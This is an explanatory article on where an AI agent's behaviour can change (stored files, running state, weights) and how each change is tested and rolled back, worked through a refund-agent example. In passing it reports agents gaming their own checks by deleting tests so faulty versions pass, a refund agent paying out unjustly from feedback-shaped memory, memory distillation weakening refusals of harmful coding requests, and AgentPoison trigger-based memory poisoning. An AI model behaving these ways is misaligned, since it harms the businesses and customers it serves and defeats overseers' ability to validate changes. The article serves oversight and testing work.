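# What an AI agent can change about itself: stored files, running state and weights, and how each change is tested and undone

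## The three places where an agent's behaviour can change

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, stored files and tools that let it carry out tasks over many steps. The model takes in text and produces more text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and stores its files. The agent can look up an order, edit a file or pay out money because the harness acts on what the model writes.

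Agents keep changing after release, such as when a company rewrites the instructions, an engineer retrains the model, or the agent saves a note about a customer. A change can be in the files the agent keeps outside the model, in the model's state while it runs, or in the model's weights, the learned numbers that define the model and that the computer loads each time it runs. Anyone approving a change needs to know its location, because that largely determines how long the change lasts, who can inspect it and how to undo it.

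### How an agent produces an action

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow the same pattern. The harness first assembles a prompt, which in Codex contains definitions of the available tools, instructions read from a file, the permissions in force, a description of the local environment and, at the end, the user's message. All of this is text, and much of it comes from storage. Software then converts the text into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words.

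The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the lists with its weights to produce new ones. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They depend on both the weights and the prompt, so the same model has different activations for every prompt. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software then picks a token according to the decoding settings. One of these, temperature, controls how often it picks a less likely token. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation.

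To produce a new token, the model refers back to the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. The software stores the intermediate results that attention needs in an attention cache, also called a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time. OpenAI explains in its guide to prompt caching that the cache holds arrays of numbers, not the tokens themselves. On recent models, an entry lasts at least 30 minutes by default, and a later request can reuse it only if its prompt begins with exactly the same content. The cache therefore saves work on a repeated prompt but does not carry a lesson from one customer's conversation into another.

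The model outputs either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. The harness runs any requested tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, sometimes hundreds of times before the final message. Some tools write files, and if the harness reads one of those files when it builds a later prompt, output from one session becomes part of the input to another. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is designed to work this way. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the agent keeps notes in a memory directory, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index file load at the start of every conversation. The agent's behaviour can therefore change from week to week even though the model has not changed.

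### Three classes of change

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, put this arrangement into a compact notation. An agent's lasting configuration is a pair (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for everything around the model: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. While the agent works there is also a short-lived state X, which includes the attention cache and intermediate plans. The probability that the agent takes an action a is then

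π<sub>θ,Σ</sub>(a | X).

A change to any one of the three symbols can change the action, and the three classes follow them closely.

An **external artifact** is anything stored outside the model that shapes the agent's later behaviour, such as a memory record, an instruction file, a tool or a skill (a saved procedure for a kind of task). A change to one is normally persistent, meaning that it lasts beyond the session in which it was made.

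**Inference-time state** is what exists only while the model is running: its activations, its attention cache and the decoding settings in force. Engineers can intervene here with a steering vector, a direction that they add to the activations during the run in order to shift the model's behaviour. If h is the list of activations at some layer and v is the vector, the model carries on with h + αv in place of h, and the number α sets the strength. Once the software stops adding the vector, the computation is the old one again. (A vector that the harness reloads at every start is a borderline case.)

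**Weights** change through training. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model on additional examples, making many small adjustments to weights so that the desired outputs become more probable. It can alter all the model's weights, or leave them unchanged and train an adapter, a small separate set of weights that engineers can load on top of the model and later remove. The best-known adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a large weight matrix W in the model, LoRA adds two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment, such as just before a training run.

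Other papers use different divisions. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) separates assets, architecture and model, while *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) orders its three levels by permanence and the amount of computation required.

### Validation and rollback

Every proposed change involves an incumbent, the version of the agent now in use, and a candidate, the changed version that might replace it. Validation means running the candidate through a validation suite, a fixed set of tests it must pass before adoption, and comparing its results with the incumbent's. The comparison should cover regressions and off-target effects as well as whether the change does its job. A regression is something the candidate gets wrong that the incumbent got right. An off-target effect is a difference in behaviour on inputs the change was not meant to affect, whether or not the new behaviour is worse.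 Some of the tests should be held-out tests, which the person or agent proposing the change could not see or use, since a proposer who knows the tests can fit the change to them.

Rollback means returning the agent to an earlier version and checking that its earlier behaviour has returned too. The check is needed because records, files, outputs or training examples that the agent produced under the influence of a change can remain after the change is reversed. For example, if a mistaken note was in memory for a month, the case summaries from that month may repeat the mistake, and deleting the note doesn't correct them.

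Researchers have paid little attention to undoing changes. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works on agents with lasting state and found that 200 dealt with writing that state, 269 with retrieving it and 27 with any form of rollback. The 27 cover different operations, from restoring a stored fact to undoing a payment, and Ding and colleagues think the figure almost certainly overstates how many works address operations like undoing a payment.

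| Class | What changes | How long it lasts by default | Who can read it | Usual test | Usual way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External artifacts | Memory records, instructions, skills, tool code | Until someone or some program edits or deletes the file | Anyone with access to the store, mostly as plain text or code | Run the same tasks with the old and the new file; run software tests on tool code | Restore the previous version of the file |
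| Inference-time state | Activations, attention cache, decoding settings | Until the run ends or the cache entry expires | Those who operate the model, as numbers | Run the same prompts with the intervention on and off, at several strengths | Stop applying it and start a fresh session |
| Weights | All the model's weights, or an adapter | Until someone loads different weights | Whoever holds the weight files, as numbers | Compare old and new model on the validation suite, including tasks unrelated to the change | Unload the adapter or reload an earlier checkpoint |

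Changes to stored files are easier to read than changes to running state or weights. Claude Code's notes are plain text that a person can open, correct or delete, whereas Ding and colleagues describe knowledge in weights as opaque to inspection and point out that nobody can delete a fact from a weight matrix the way they can delete a row from a database. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about both cache state and parameters: their influence is harder to observe than that of explicit memory, so governing them depends on records of origin and regression tests. Even with stored files, a person can read a rule in full and still not know how often the agent will follow it. Anthropic warns that Claude treats its memory files as context, with no guarantee of strict compliance.

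### One fault, corrected three ways

Suppose a shop's support agent has two tools, one that looks up an order's delivery status and one that issues refunds. When customers write to say that a parcel never came, the agent refunds them without checking whether it arrived, and some of these customers did receive their parcels.

Such a habit can develop from stored experience alone. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give the example of a service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback, so it starts offering refunds nobody asked for. They tested the general pattern with 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. In each case they left the model's weights unchanged, placed a hand-written history of past actions and feedback in the prompt, and then posed a new query. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5, took the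 action that had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business.

If the change is stored as a **memory record**, the harness saves two sentences and adds them to the prompt from the next session on: before refunding a missing parcel, look up its delivery status; if the carrier recorded a delivery, pass the case to a person. The likely harm is that the agent also applies the rule to goods that arrived broken, and stops refunding customers who are owed money. Memory can also do harm beyond the task it was stored for. When Shao and colleagues had a coding agent distil strategies from its own past work and gave it those strategies as context, its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

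*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) describes the usual way to make a **steering vector**. Researchers write one set of prompts to bring out a trait and another to suppress it, and a second model filters out responses that do not fit. They run the model on what remains, record the activations at a chosen layer, average each set and subtract one average from the other. For the refund agent, one set would hold conversations in which it looks up the delivery before deciding, and the other would hold conversations in which it pays straight away. During live conversations, the software adds the resulting vector to the activations, which makes the agent more likely to check the delivery first.

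There is reasonable evidence that steering can make this kind of change. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that vectors increased or decreased backtracking and the testing of examples on 50 unseen reasoning tasks. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) is closer to the refund case. Its vector makes an agent call tools more often when α is positive and less often when α is negative. However, that vector captures a general readiness to call tools, and issuing a refund is itself a tool call, so a careless fix could increase both checks and unjustified refunds. The vector has to be based on the contrast between checking first and not checking, and only testing can show whether it separates the two.

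It is less certain how well a vector carries over to new conversations. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that a tool-calling direction fitted on one controlled set of requests kept working on new tasks and interfaces, but *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which vectors worked less well, failed or had the opposite effect on some inputs. Vectors are also poor at storing details. The experiments in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) support keeping skills in vectors and facts in text, so the inclination to check could go into the vector while the instruction about passing cases to a person stays in a file.

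**As an adapter.** People collect transcripts of the faulty refunds and correct them, so that in each one the agent looks up the delivery and then pays, declines or passes the case on. They fine-tune an adapter on the corrected transcripts and load it with the model. The prompt no longer needs the rule, because the behaviour now comes from the weights. The adapter could break anything else the model does, such as refusing to give one customer's address to another. Shao and colleagues saw safety scores fall in every model they tested that had trained on self-generated data. Transcripts corrected by people are less risky training data, so that result is a reason to test this adapter widely, but it doesn't predict that the adapter's safety scores will fall.

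Stored text and training use resources at different times. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) notes that stored text lengthens prompts and makes the model reason through the same material at every use, while training requires computing, validation, storage and a way to roll back. Keeping two sentences about parcels as text obviously takes fewer resources than training the model on them, but with a few thousand such rules, training could take fewer.

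### Who makes the change

"An agent changing itself" can mean anything from the agent writing a note alone to people running training that it proposed. Claude Code's automatic memory is on by default, and the agent saves what seems useful for later without being asked. In the training case, the agent suggests an adapter and perhaps supplies the transcripts, but people choose the data, run the training and load the result.

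Ren and colleagues distinguish between direct and indirect ways an agent can change itself. An agent changes itself directly when its own actions edit its prompts, memory or tools, and indirectly when its behaviour generates data or ratings that a separate procedure uses to update the weights. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) use a scale that runs from "proto-evolution", such as prompting that responds to feedback, to agents that diagnose and reconfigure themselves with no human involvement.

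Some weight changes happen without a person's involvement, though. TMEM, one of the systems that Ding and colleagues review, updates LoRA weights in the middle of a task. People also often make the simplest kind of change, which is editing a stored file. The agent might write the refund rule into its memory after a complaint, or a manager might type it into the same file, and the model would receive the same text either way.

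## Sorting a proposed change into its class

Descriptions of a change often leave out where it was made. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) gives the example of a medical change log which records that staff fine-tuned a model on recent hospital data and brought in new clinical guidelines. An auditor can't tell from this whether the original weights changed, whether the guidelines are now in the weights or in documents that the system looks up, or whether the update is a temporary patch. The paper's corrected entry lists two changes that the hospital could undo separately: an adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged, and a new set of guideline documents for the system to search.

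### Four questions

A reviewer can sort most changes by asking four questions in order, and should answer them from the files rather than the change's description, which may be wrong.

1. After a full restart, which stored bytes differ from before?
2. What loads those bytes, and when?
3. Do they reach the model as text, as an operation on its activations or output probabilities, or as weights?
4. Does the change alter the process that proposes or judges later changes?

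To answer the restart question, the reviewer stops every process, clears the caches, restarts the agent and compares its stored files with a copy from before the change. The comparison has to include the memory directory, configuration files, tool code, adapters and any database the tools write to. If nothing differs, the change was to inference-time state and is now gone. Many companies rent a model over a network and never hold its weight files, so they can't compare those. Afdideh and colleagues note that such access generally limits a company to changing what goes into the prompt or how much the model searches before it answers, so these companies also have fewer changes to worry about.

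A file that nothing loads has no effect on behaviour. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* defines a stored record as part of an agent's evolution only if the agent later reuses it. In Claude Code, for example, only the first 200 lines of the memory index load automatically, so a refund rule on line 240 would be missing from the prompt unless the agent opened the file. The reviewer also has to consider what might load a file later. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes an attack called AgentPoison, which plants ordinary-looking entries in a memory or document store. These entries are retrieved only when a request contains a chosen trigger. The survey therefore separates permission to store something from permission to let it influence a decision.

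The answer to the third question determines the class. Bytes that reach the model as text are an external artifact. Tool code is also an external artifact, although the model may receive only its results. Bytes that make the software alter activations or output probabilities change inference-time state. Bytes that the model computes with as learned numbers are weights.

A change in any class can also affect how later changes are made. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes the rules that govern a system's behaviour, the mechanisms that can change those rules, and the criteria for deciding which changes to keep. For the refund agent, the instruction to look up a delivery is a rule, the routine that turns complaints into memory records is a mechanism, and the validation suite is a criterion. All three could be text files in one directory, and a reviewer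 who considered only the class would treat them alike.

For cases where the files don't show which of these has changed, Koch proposes a transfer test. Changing a rule should alter what the agent has learned but leave how it learns mostly the same, while changing the mechanism should alter how it learns across several tasks. If an edit affected only the missing-parcel rule, the agent should learn a new rule about gift cards as readily as before.

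### Where a change sits and how long it lasts

A stored note can outlast a change to the weights. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* orders its levels by permanence and cost together, which comes close to treating notes as temporary and weights as permanent. At its lowest level, the agent writes a lesson into long-term memory after a failure and retrieves it for similar tasks. That lesson stays until someone deletes it, so it could easily outlast an adapter that the company retires after a month.

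*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) divides a model's internal memory into weights and latent state, meaning the activations and other intermediate results of a run. It describes latent state as not durable. This is true by default, but a program can save a set of activations, or a vector computed from them, and load it again later.

Afdideh and colleagues avoid the problem by classifying mechanism and persistence separately. A customer's message and a company's standing instructions both act on the model as text in the prompt, but the message lasts only for the request, while the company keeps the instructions in a versioned file. Persistence can also differ within a single system, where a collection of guideline documents persists but the passage that the software copies into a prompt does not. Afdideh and colleagues recommend documenting persistence in the model's parameters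 separately from persistence in the system as a whole.

A temporary change can still do permanent harm. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that text that exists for only one model call can still cause an irreversible tool call. If the shop tries out a steering vector for one afternoon and the vector makes the agent readier to pay, the money it spends is gone even though no file has changed. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) counts an agent as self-evolving only if its modifications last across sessions. That condition makes sense for studying how changes accumulate, but a reviewer who used it to decide what to inspect would miss the steering vector.

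### Hard cases

| Change | What differs on disk after a restart | How it acts | Class | When it is in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector loaded in every session | The vector file | Adds to activations | Inference-time state, made persistent by a file | Every session |
| Cached prompt prefix | Normally nothing | Supplies saved results of processing text | Inference-time state | Until the entry expires |
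| Temperature in a configuration file | The configuration file | Rescales output probabilities | Inference-time state, made persistent by a file | Every session |
| Adapter loaded for one request | The adapter file | Adds to the weights | Weights | During that request |
| Weights adjusted in a session, then discarded | Nothing, if the discard works | Changes the weights for a time | Inference-time state | During that session |
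| Skill containing code | The skill's folder | Text in the prompt, plus code that the harness runs | External artifact | Whenever the agent uses the skill |
| Edit to the agent's own tests | The test file | Usually has no effect on the agent at work | External artifact | From the next proposed change onward |

**A saved steering vector** works like a change to running state but lasts like a stored file. Afdideh and colleagues list steering as transient and stores of steering vectors as persistent, versioned artifacts. The reviewer should test the vector as an intervention on the running model and remove it like a file.

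There is a further complication, which comes from the arithmetic. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, where x is its input and b is a fixed list of numbers in the weight file. If the software adds αv to the output for every token, the result is

Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv).

An engineer could write b + αv into the weight file in place of b, delete the vector and get the same behaviour. It would then be a weight change. No behavioural test could tell the two versions apart, so the class is a fact about where to find the change and how to remove it. (The trick doesn't work for a vector that the software adds only to some tokens or some conversations.)

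**A cached prompt prefix** usually doesn't count as a separate change. When someone edits the refund instructions, the old cache entry no longer matches the prompt and goes unused, so the reviewer should look at the text. But someone can also alter the cached numbers directly. KVEraser, a method covered in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, does this by removing the influence of a piece of text from the cache after the model has processed it. The cache then no longer corresponds to the prompt that produced it, so the reviewer should record the erasure as a change to inference-time state.

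**Decoding settings** are easy to misclassify because their configuration file looks like any other text file, but the model never reads it. The model gives each possible next token a score z, and the software makes the token's probability proportional to e<sup>z/T</sup>, where T is the temperature. Suppose the token that begins a delivery lookup scores 2 higher than the one that begins a refund. The odds of the lookup over the refund are then e<sup>2/T</sup>, which is about 55 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5, 7 to 1 at 1 and less than 3 to 1 at 2. Editing the temperature can therefore change how often the agent issues a refund without first checking the delivery.

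Even temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a number T, can be classified in different ways. Afdideh and colleagues list it as an example of calibration, the adjustment of a model's expressed confidence to match how often it is right, and they class calibration as an update to parameters. Here temperature scaling counts as inference-time state because the software applies it after the model has produced its scores, and the weight files stay the same.

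**An adapter loaded for one request** is a weight change with a brief effect, and the rule that decides when to load it needs testing as carefully as the adapter. Suppose the harness loads the refund adapter only when a customer reports a missing parcel, and a manager then widens the rule to cover every conversation. The manager has edited an external artifact and left the weight files unchanged, but the model now computes with W + BA in conversations where nobody has tested the adapter, so the edit needs the same tests as a weight change.

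**Weights adjusted during a session and then discarded** could reasonably be classed as either weights or inference-time state. They go with inference-time state here because they don't exist until the session is under way, so a reviewer can't run a validation suite on them beforehand and can test only the procedure that produces them. TMEM, the system mentioned earlier that updates LoRA weights in the middle of a task, makes changes of this kind. If it saved the updated weights, those changes would move to the weights class.

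Afdideh and colleagues note that steering's changes to activations clear by themselves when the session ends, whereas the software has to restore adjusted weights explicitly. They suggest validating that it does. The restart comparison can miss a failure to restore the weights. If the server keeps running between customers, the second customer may get weights adjusted for the first, and a restart would erase the evidence. The reviewer should therefore also compare the weights in memory when a session ends, before any restart.

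Changing weights is also less distinct from ordinary prompting than it seems. Ren and colleagues describe the attention cache as producing temporary, context-dependent weight changes while the model reads. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* mentions methods that treat hidden state as "fast weights" and update it with small optimization steps during a run.

**A skill containing code** needs two kinds of test, one for its instructions and one for its code. Calling something a skill doesn't determine its class, because an agent can store a skill as a tool, an instruction, a memory entry, control logic or even weights, as Ren and colleagues point out. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form, which is instructions for a task with optional scripts and reference material. A refund skill might contain instructions to check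 the delivery and a script that queries the carrier's server. If the script returns "not delivered" whenever the server is slow to respond, the agent will refund parcels that arrived, even though the instructions are correct. The reviewer should also check what the script can do. A script that can rewrite the agent's prompts or start a training job makes further changes when it runs, and each of those needs sorting too.

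**An edit to the agent's own tests** can let a faulty version pass later, even though the working agent doesn't load the test file and handles today's refunds as before. Suppose the edit deletes the test in which a customer with a broken lamp gets their money back. The next candidate can then refuse such customers and still pass. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns that when the evaluator changes along with the agent, a benchmark can miss the drift even if it records every update, because the standard for keeping updates has changed too.

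Koch argues that any definite judgement of a change relies on some criterion that stays fixed during the judgement. If the reviewer uses the old tests to judge the new ones, the old tests are that criterion. Otherwise, the reviewer needs to state what the criterion is. The reviewer should at least run both the old and the edited suites on the next candidate.

How far agents already go in revising their own evaluation criteria depends on what counts as a revision. Zhou and colleagues describe Hyperagents, a system in which the part that proposes improvements can itself be modified. Koch finds no uncontroversial case of an AI system revising its own evaluation criterion, and notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, still selects versions by external criteria. An agent that deletes a test has edited the criterion if the test suite alone determines which changes are accepted,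 but not if people still approve every change with that test in mind, because their judgement is then the criterion.

### Whether the agent changed itself

The four questions don't cover who made the change. For most weight changes this is disputed, because a separate training program does the work. According to Koch, the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is only the model, an outside pipeline that fine-tunes it has modified it, and the model has not modified itself. If the system also includes the training program and whatever starts it, that larger system has modified itself. Koch adds that widening the boundary only changes what one is talking about and gives the model no new ability.

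Ren and colleagues use a broader definition, in which indirect self-change can go through an external optimizer. It would include SEAL, a system whose model writes its own training material. Zhou and colleagues also label SEAL a "self" update, because the model produces the material. For Koch, the answer would depend on whether the optimizer is inside the boundary.

People train and load the refund adapter, so on Koch's account the model alone has not modified itself. The adapter is a weight change on either view and needs the same tests. The boundary matters more for oversight, because saying "the agent retrained itself" can hide the fact that a person started the run and could have stopped it or, in a fully automatic pipeline, that nobody could have stopped it.

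### Other ways to divide the field

The three classes are a working convention that no standard or law prescribes. Afdideh and colleagues note that the EU AI Act attaches consequences to a "substantial modification" without defining fine-tuning in technical terms. The European Commission's guidelines add a threshold of one third of the computation used in training, which could miss interventions that use little computation, such as steering.

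Many researchers use two classes. Zhou and colleagues separate parametric changes, which alter weights, from non-parametric ones. *ENGRAM* (November 2026) sorts earlier methods in much the same way, by whether they update the acting model's weights or keep experience, skills or prompts outside it. Readers can tell from the class whether anyone trained the model. However, a one-line note and a thousand-line program are both non-parametric. Zhou and colleagues address this by dividing the non-parametric class into context, memory, skills, harness code and a remainder. A saved steering vector would presumably go in the remainder.

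Ren and colleagues draw the line between model and scaffold in nearly the same place. Their division suits a survey of lasting improvement, but it has no middle class for changes to running state, because the configuration (θ, Σ) leaves out the short-lived state X. If an engineer steers the model's activations, for example, the recorded configuration stays the same.

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) uses five layers: pretraining, post-training alignment (training that shapes a model's refusals and default conduct), self-narrative (files that describe the agent's character), memory, and weight-level adaptation such as self-directed fine-tuning. Three of the five are weights, none is running state, and tool code has no layer of its own. Separating the weights by when they were set helps a reviewer work out which earlier training a new adapter might override. But the reviewer can't find these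 layers in the files once an engineer has merged W + BA into a single matrix, because the matrix doesn't record which layer its values came from.

Tallam's separation of self-narrative from memory is more helpful in practice. Tallam rates a character file as highly observable because people can compare, approve and revert versions of it, and rates memory as medium because its influence on later decisions is harder to see. These ratings are also part of a score for how hard each layer is to govern.

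The three-way division doesn't show how much authority a change carries. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* gives the example of an instruction to choose the fastest option for a user even if it costs more. Stored as a preference, the instruction personalizes one user's service. As a workflow policy, it can direct many later tasks, and in a template for tool calls, it can affect purchases. All of these are external artifacts, so sorting by class alone would not distinguish them. The reviewer therefore also has to ask what loads the stored text.

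The taxonomy by Afdideh and colleagues is the most detailed of these. It classifies 48 techniques on six axes: mechanism, goal, data, persistence, scope (how much of the model's structure is affected) and type of model. They also grouped the techniques into nine families and checked whether members of a family had similar profiles. The average silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are compact and well separated, was close to zero, so a technique's family name is a poor guide to the rest of its profile.

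Six axes are a lot for a shop with one support agent. The taxonomy also excludes output filters, post-processing rules and human review, so a refund limit enforced in code would probably fall outside it. The shop can use the most useful part of the taxonomy by recording the mechanism and the persistence of each change separately. Those two entries are enough to distinguish a steering vector tried for one afternoon from the same vector loaded every morning.

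## How much testing a change needs, and why lasting changes need more

A steering vector that the shop loads every morning needs many more test runs than one it tries for a single afternoon, though each run takes the same amount of work. A fault that affects one conversation in a thousand will probably not appear in an afternoon with fifty customers, but it will appear repeatedly in a busy shop that keeps the vector for a year.

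### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a new memory record makes the refund agent decide wrongly in a fraction e of conversations. If the test cases are independent and resemble live conversations, the agent passes one case with probability 1 − e and passes all of n cases with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. The tester wants an agent this faulty to get through only rarely, say with probability a or less. Setting (1 − e)<sup>n</sup> ≤ a and taking logarithms gives

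n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − e).

Ruling out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes 59 cases without a single failure. Ruling out 1% takes 299, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. The number of cases needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

People tend to ask for much less testing. A common rule is to let an agent take an action alone after a person has approved it ten times without a problem. Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that this cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

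Requiring zero failures can also reject good candidates. A candidate whose true failure rate is 0.1%, ten times better than the 1% standard, still has about a 26% chance of failing at least one of 299 cases. A tester can allow one failure, but has to decide that before starting and run 473 cases.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so fifty rewordings of the same complaint, or fifty runs of one case, do not count as fifty cases. Repeated runs are still useful, because a single pass is weak evidence. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) points out that a model's output varies between runs even at zero temperature, because of rounding and the way servers group requests. It proposes counting a case as passed only if the agent succeeds in all of k separate trials, with k between 3 and 5. An agent that handles a case correctly 80% of the time would pass a single trial 80% of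 the time but five in a row only 33% of the time. However, sixty cases run five times each still cover only sixty situations, and if none of them involves a gift card, the 300 runs don't test how the agent handles gift cards.

### Comparing the candidate with the incumbent

A clean test puts a limit on the candidate's failure rate but doesn't show whether the incumbent was any worse. To compare them, the tester runs both versions on the same cases. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses the standard method, which discards every case that both versions get right or both get wrong. The remaining cases are called discordant pairs. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it has at most an even chance of being the version that is right in each pair.

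Say the shop runs 200 refund cases. Both versions get the same 180 right and the same 8 wrong, the candidate alone gets 10 right, and the incumbent alone gets 2 right. The candidate scores 95% and the incumbent 91%. If the tester had used a different set of cases for each version, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. With paired cases, only the 12 on which the versions differ count, and a fair coin gives ten or more heads in twelve tosses about 1.9% of the time. Pairing gives stronger evidence from the same scores because it removes the noise from some cases being harder than others.

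The two cases that only the incumbent got right are regressions, and someone should read them whatever the overall result. If the candidate gave one customer another customer's address, ten better refund decisions don't make up for it.

### Looking at the results more than once

The figure of 1.9% holds only if the tester chose the 200 cases in advance and looked at the result once. Someone who checks after every case and stops at the first favourable result gives a useless candidate many chances to pass by luck, and it eventually will if testing continues long enough. Trying many candidates causes a similar problem. If each of 20 useless candidates has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%.

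Agents that edit themselves can quickly adopt changes that don't help. ZayxShawn had a second model repeatedly try to improve the prompts of small language models, and kept an edit whenever it raised the score on the same few problems. In one setting where no real improvement was available, the agents still adopted 13 to 21 edits per run. In a separate audit on 120 fresh problems, 72–100% of these edits had not helped. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

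There is a kind of test that allows repeated looks. It treats the evidence as a bet, starting with a stake of E = 1. After each discordant pair the tester updates the stake:

E ← E × (1 + λ) if the candidate won, and E ← E × (1 − λ) if it lost.

ZayxShawn sets λ to 0.5, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/a is at most a. With a = 5%, the tester accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5<sup>8</sup> is about 25.6.

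Statisticians call such a running stake an e-process. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) contrasts it with the p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, which requires a sample size fixed in advance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-processes for audits in which earlier results influence the choice of the next case. This freedom has a price. In the refund example, ten wins and two losses leave the stake at 14.4, so the candidate that passed the fixed test might not pass this one. (It would pass if the losses came late enough, because the stake would already have reached 20.)

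With this rule, ZayxShawn's agents adopted fewer than one edit per run when there was nothing to gain. In another setting, they still found a large improvement planted among the proposals. The models had at most 3 billion parameters and all the edits were to prompts, so these tests don't show how well the rule works for large agents. The guarantee also covers each candidate separately, so an agent that proposes 100 useless edits could still adopt up to five of them on average.

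Eight discordant pairs may be enough to show that a candidate is better, but they give almost no information about a fault that occurs once in a thousand conversations. A lasting change therefore usually needs both the paired test to show its benefit and a much larger clean test to check for rare harm.

### What duration adds

Suppose a change causes a fault in 0.5% of calls to the model. In a session of 200 calls, the expected number of failures is one, and there is a 37% chance of none. If the shop then makes the change permanent, the agent handles 100,000 calls a day and nobody notices the fault for three days, the expected number of failures rises to 1,500, because the same fault rate applies to 300,000 calls.

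In general, if N is the number of calls before someone stops the change, the expected number of failures is eN. A shop that can tolerate F failures needs a rate no higher than F/N, so by the rule of three it needs about

n ≈ 3N/F

clean cases. The test grows in direct proportion to N. To keep the expected number of failures over those 300,000 calls to one, the shop would need almost 900,000 clean cases, three times as many as the live calls it is trying to protect.

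At that point it is easier to reduce N. If monitoring caught the fault within an hour, the agent would have made about 4,200 calls, with about 21 failures. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends releasing agents in stages. The candidate first replays known failures, then faces stress tests in a simulated environment, and then handles a small share of live traffic with automatic rollback (a canary release). A canary with 1% of the shop's traffic would limit three days' exposure to 3,000 calls and about 15 failures. But a canary only helps with failures that somebody can detect, and customers seldom report refunds they weren't owed.

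How many failures are tolerable depends on what each one does. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, add up the expected cost of a request as

C = C<sub>infer</sub> + C<sub>retry</sub> + C<sub>review</sub> + Σ p<sub>k</sub>L<sub>k</sub>,

where the first three terms are the costs of running the model, retrying and human review, p<sub>k</sub> is the probability of failure type k, and L<sub>k</sub> is the damage it does. A mistaken refund is one of their examples of a failure with a price. They leave severe harms such as disclosing sensitive personal data out of the sum and give each a maximum probability instead, so that savings elsewhere cannot pay for them. The shop might accept 300 mistaken refunds in three days while setting a far lower limit for leaked addresses.

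Fixed pass marks don't take any of this into account. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) requires a safety pass rate of at least 95% and describes this as near-zero tolerance. If the tests resembled ordinary conversations, an agent with a 5% failure rate would produce ten failures in a 200-call session and 5,000 a day in the busy shop. (Safety tests are often harder than ordinary conversations, so the live rate could be much lower.)

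### What the tests cost

Most published prices are for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, is the closest to the refund agent. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $0.44 per task on it, with a range from $0.01 to $3.61. At the median price, the clean tests would cost roughly the following, not counting pay for people to write the cases or check the answers.

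| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Cost at $0.44 a case | Expected failures in 200 calls at that rate | Expected failures in 300,000 calls at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $26 | 10 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 299 | $130 | 2 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $1,300 | 0.2 | 300 |
| 1 in 300,000 | about 900,000 | $395,000 | less than 0.001 | 1 |

Testing the current version on the same cases doubles the cost, and running each case five times multiplies it by five. Harder tasks also cost more per trial. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *EarlyEval* that, at June 2026 prices, one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, cost $715 to $935 depending on the model, and a pass through a related benchmark with images cost up to $2,270. They note that teams pay again each time they change the prompt, the harness or the model.

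Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times to measure reliability would have cost about $320,000. The article also warns that a lab that can fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model can no longer assume it can afford the benchmarks. An adapter could therefore cost less to train than to test. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers of the most advanced models said they were also getting far less time to test before release.

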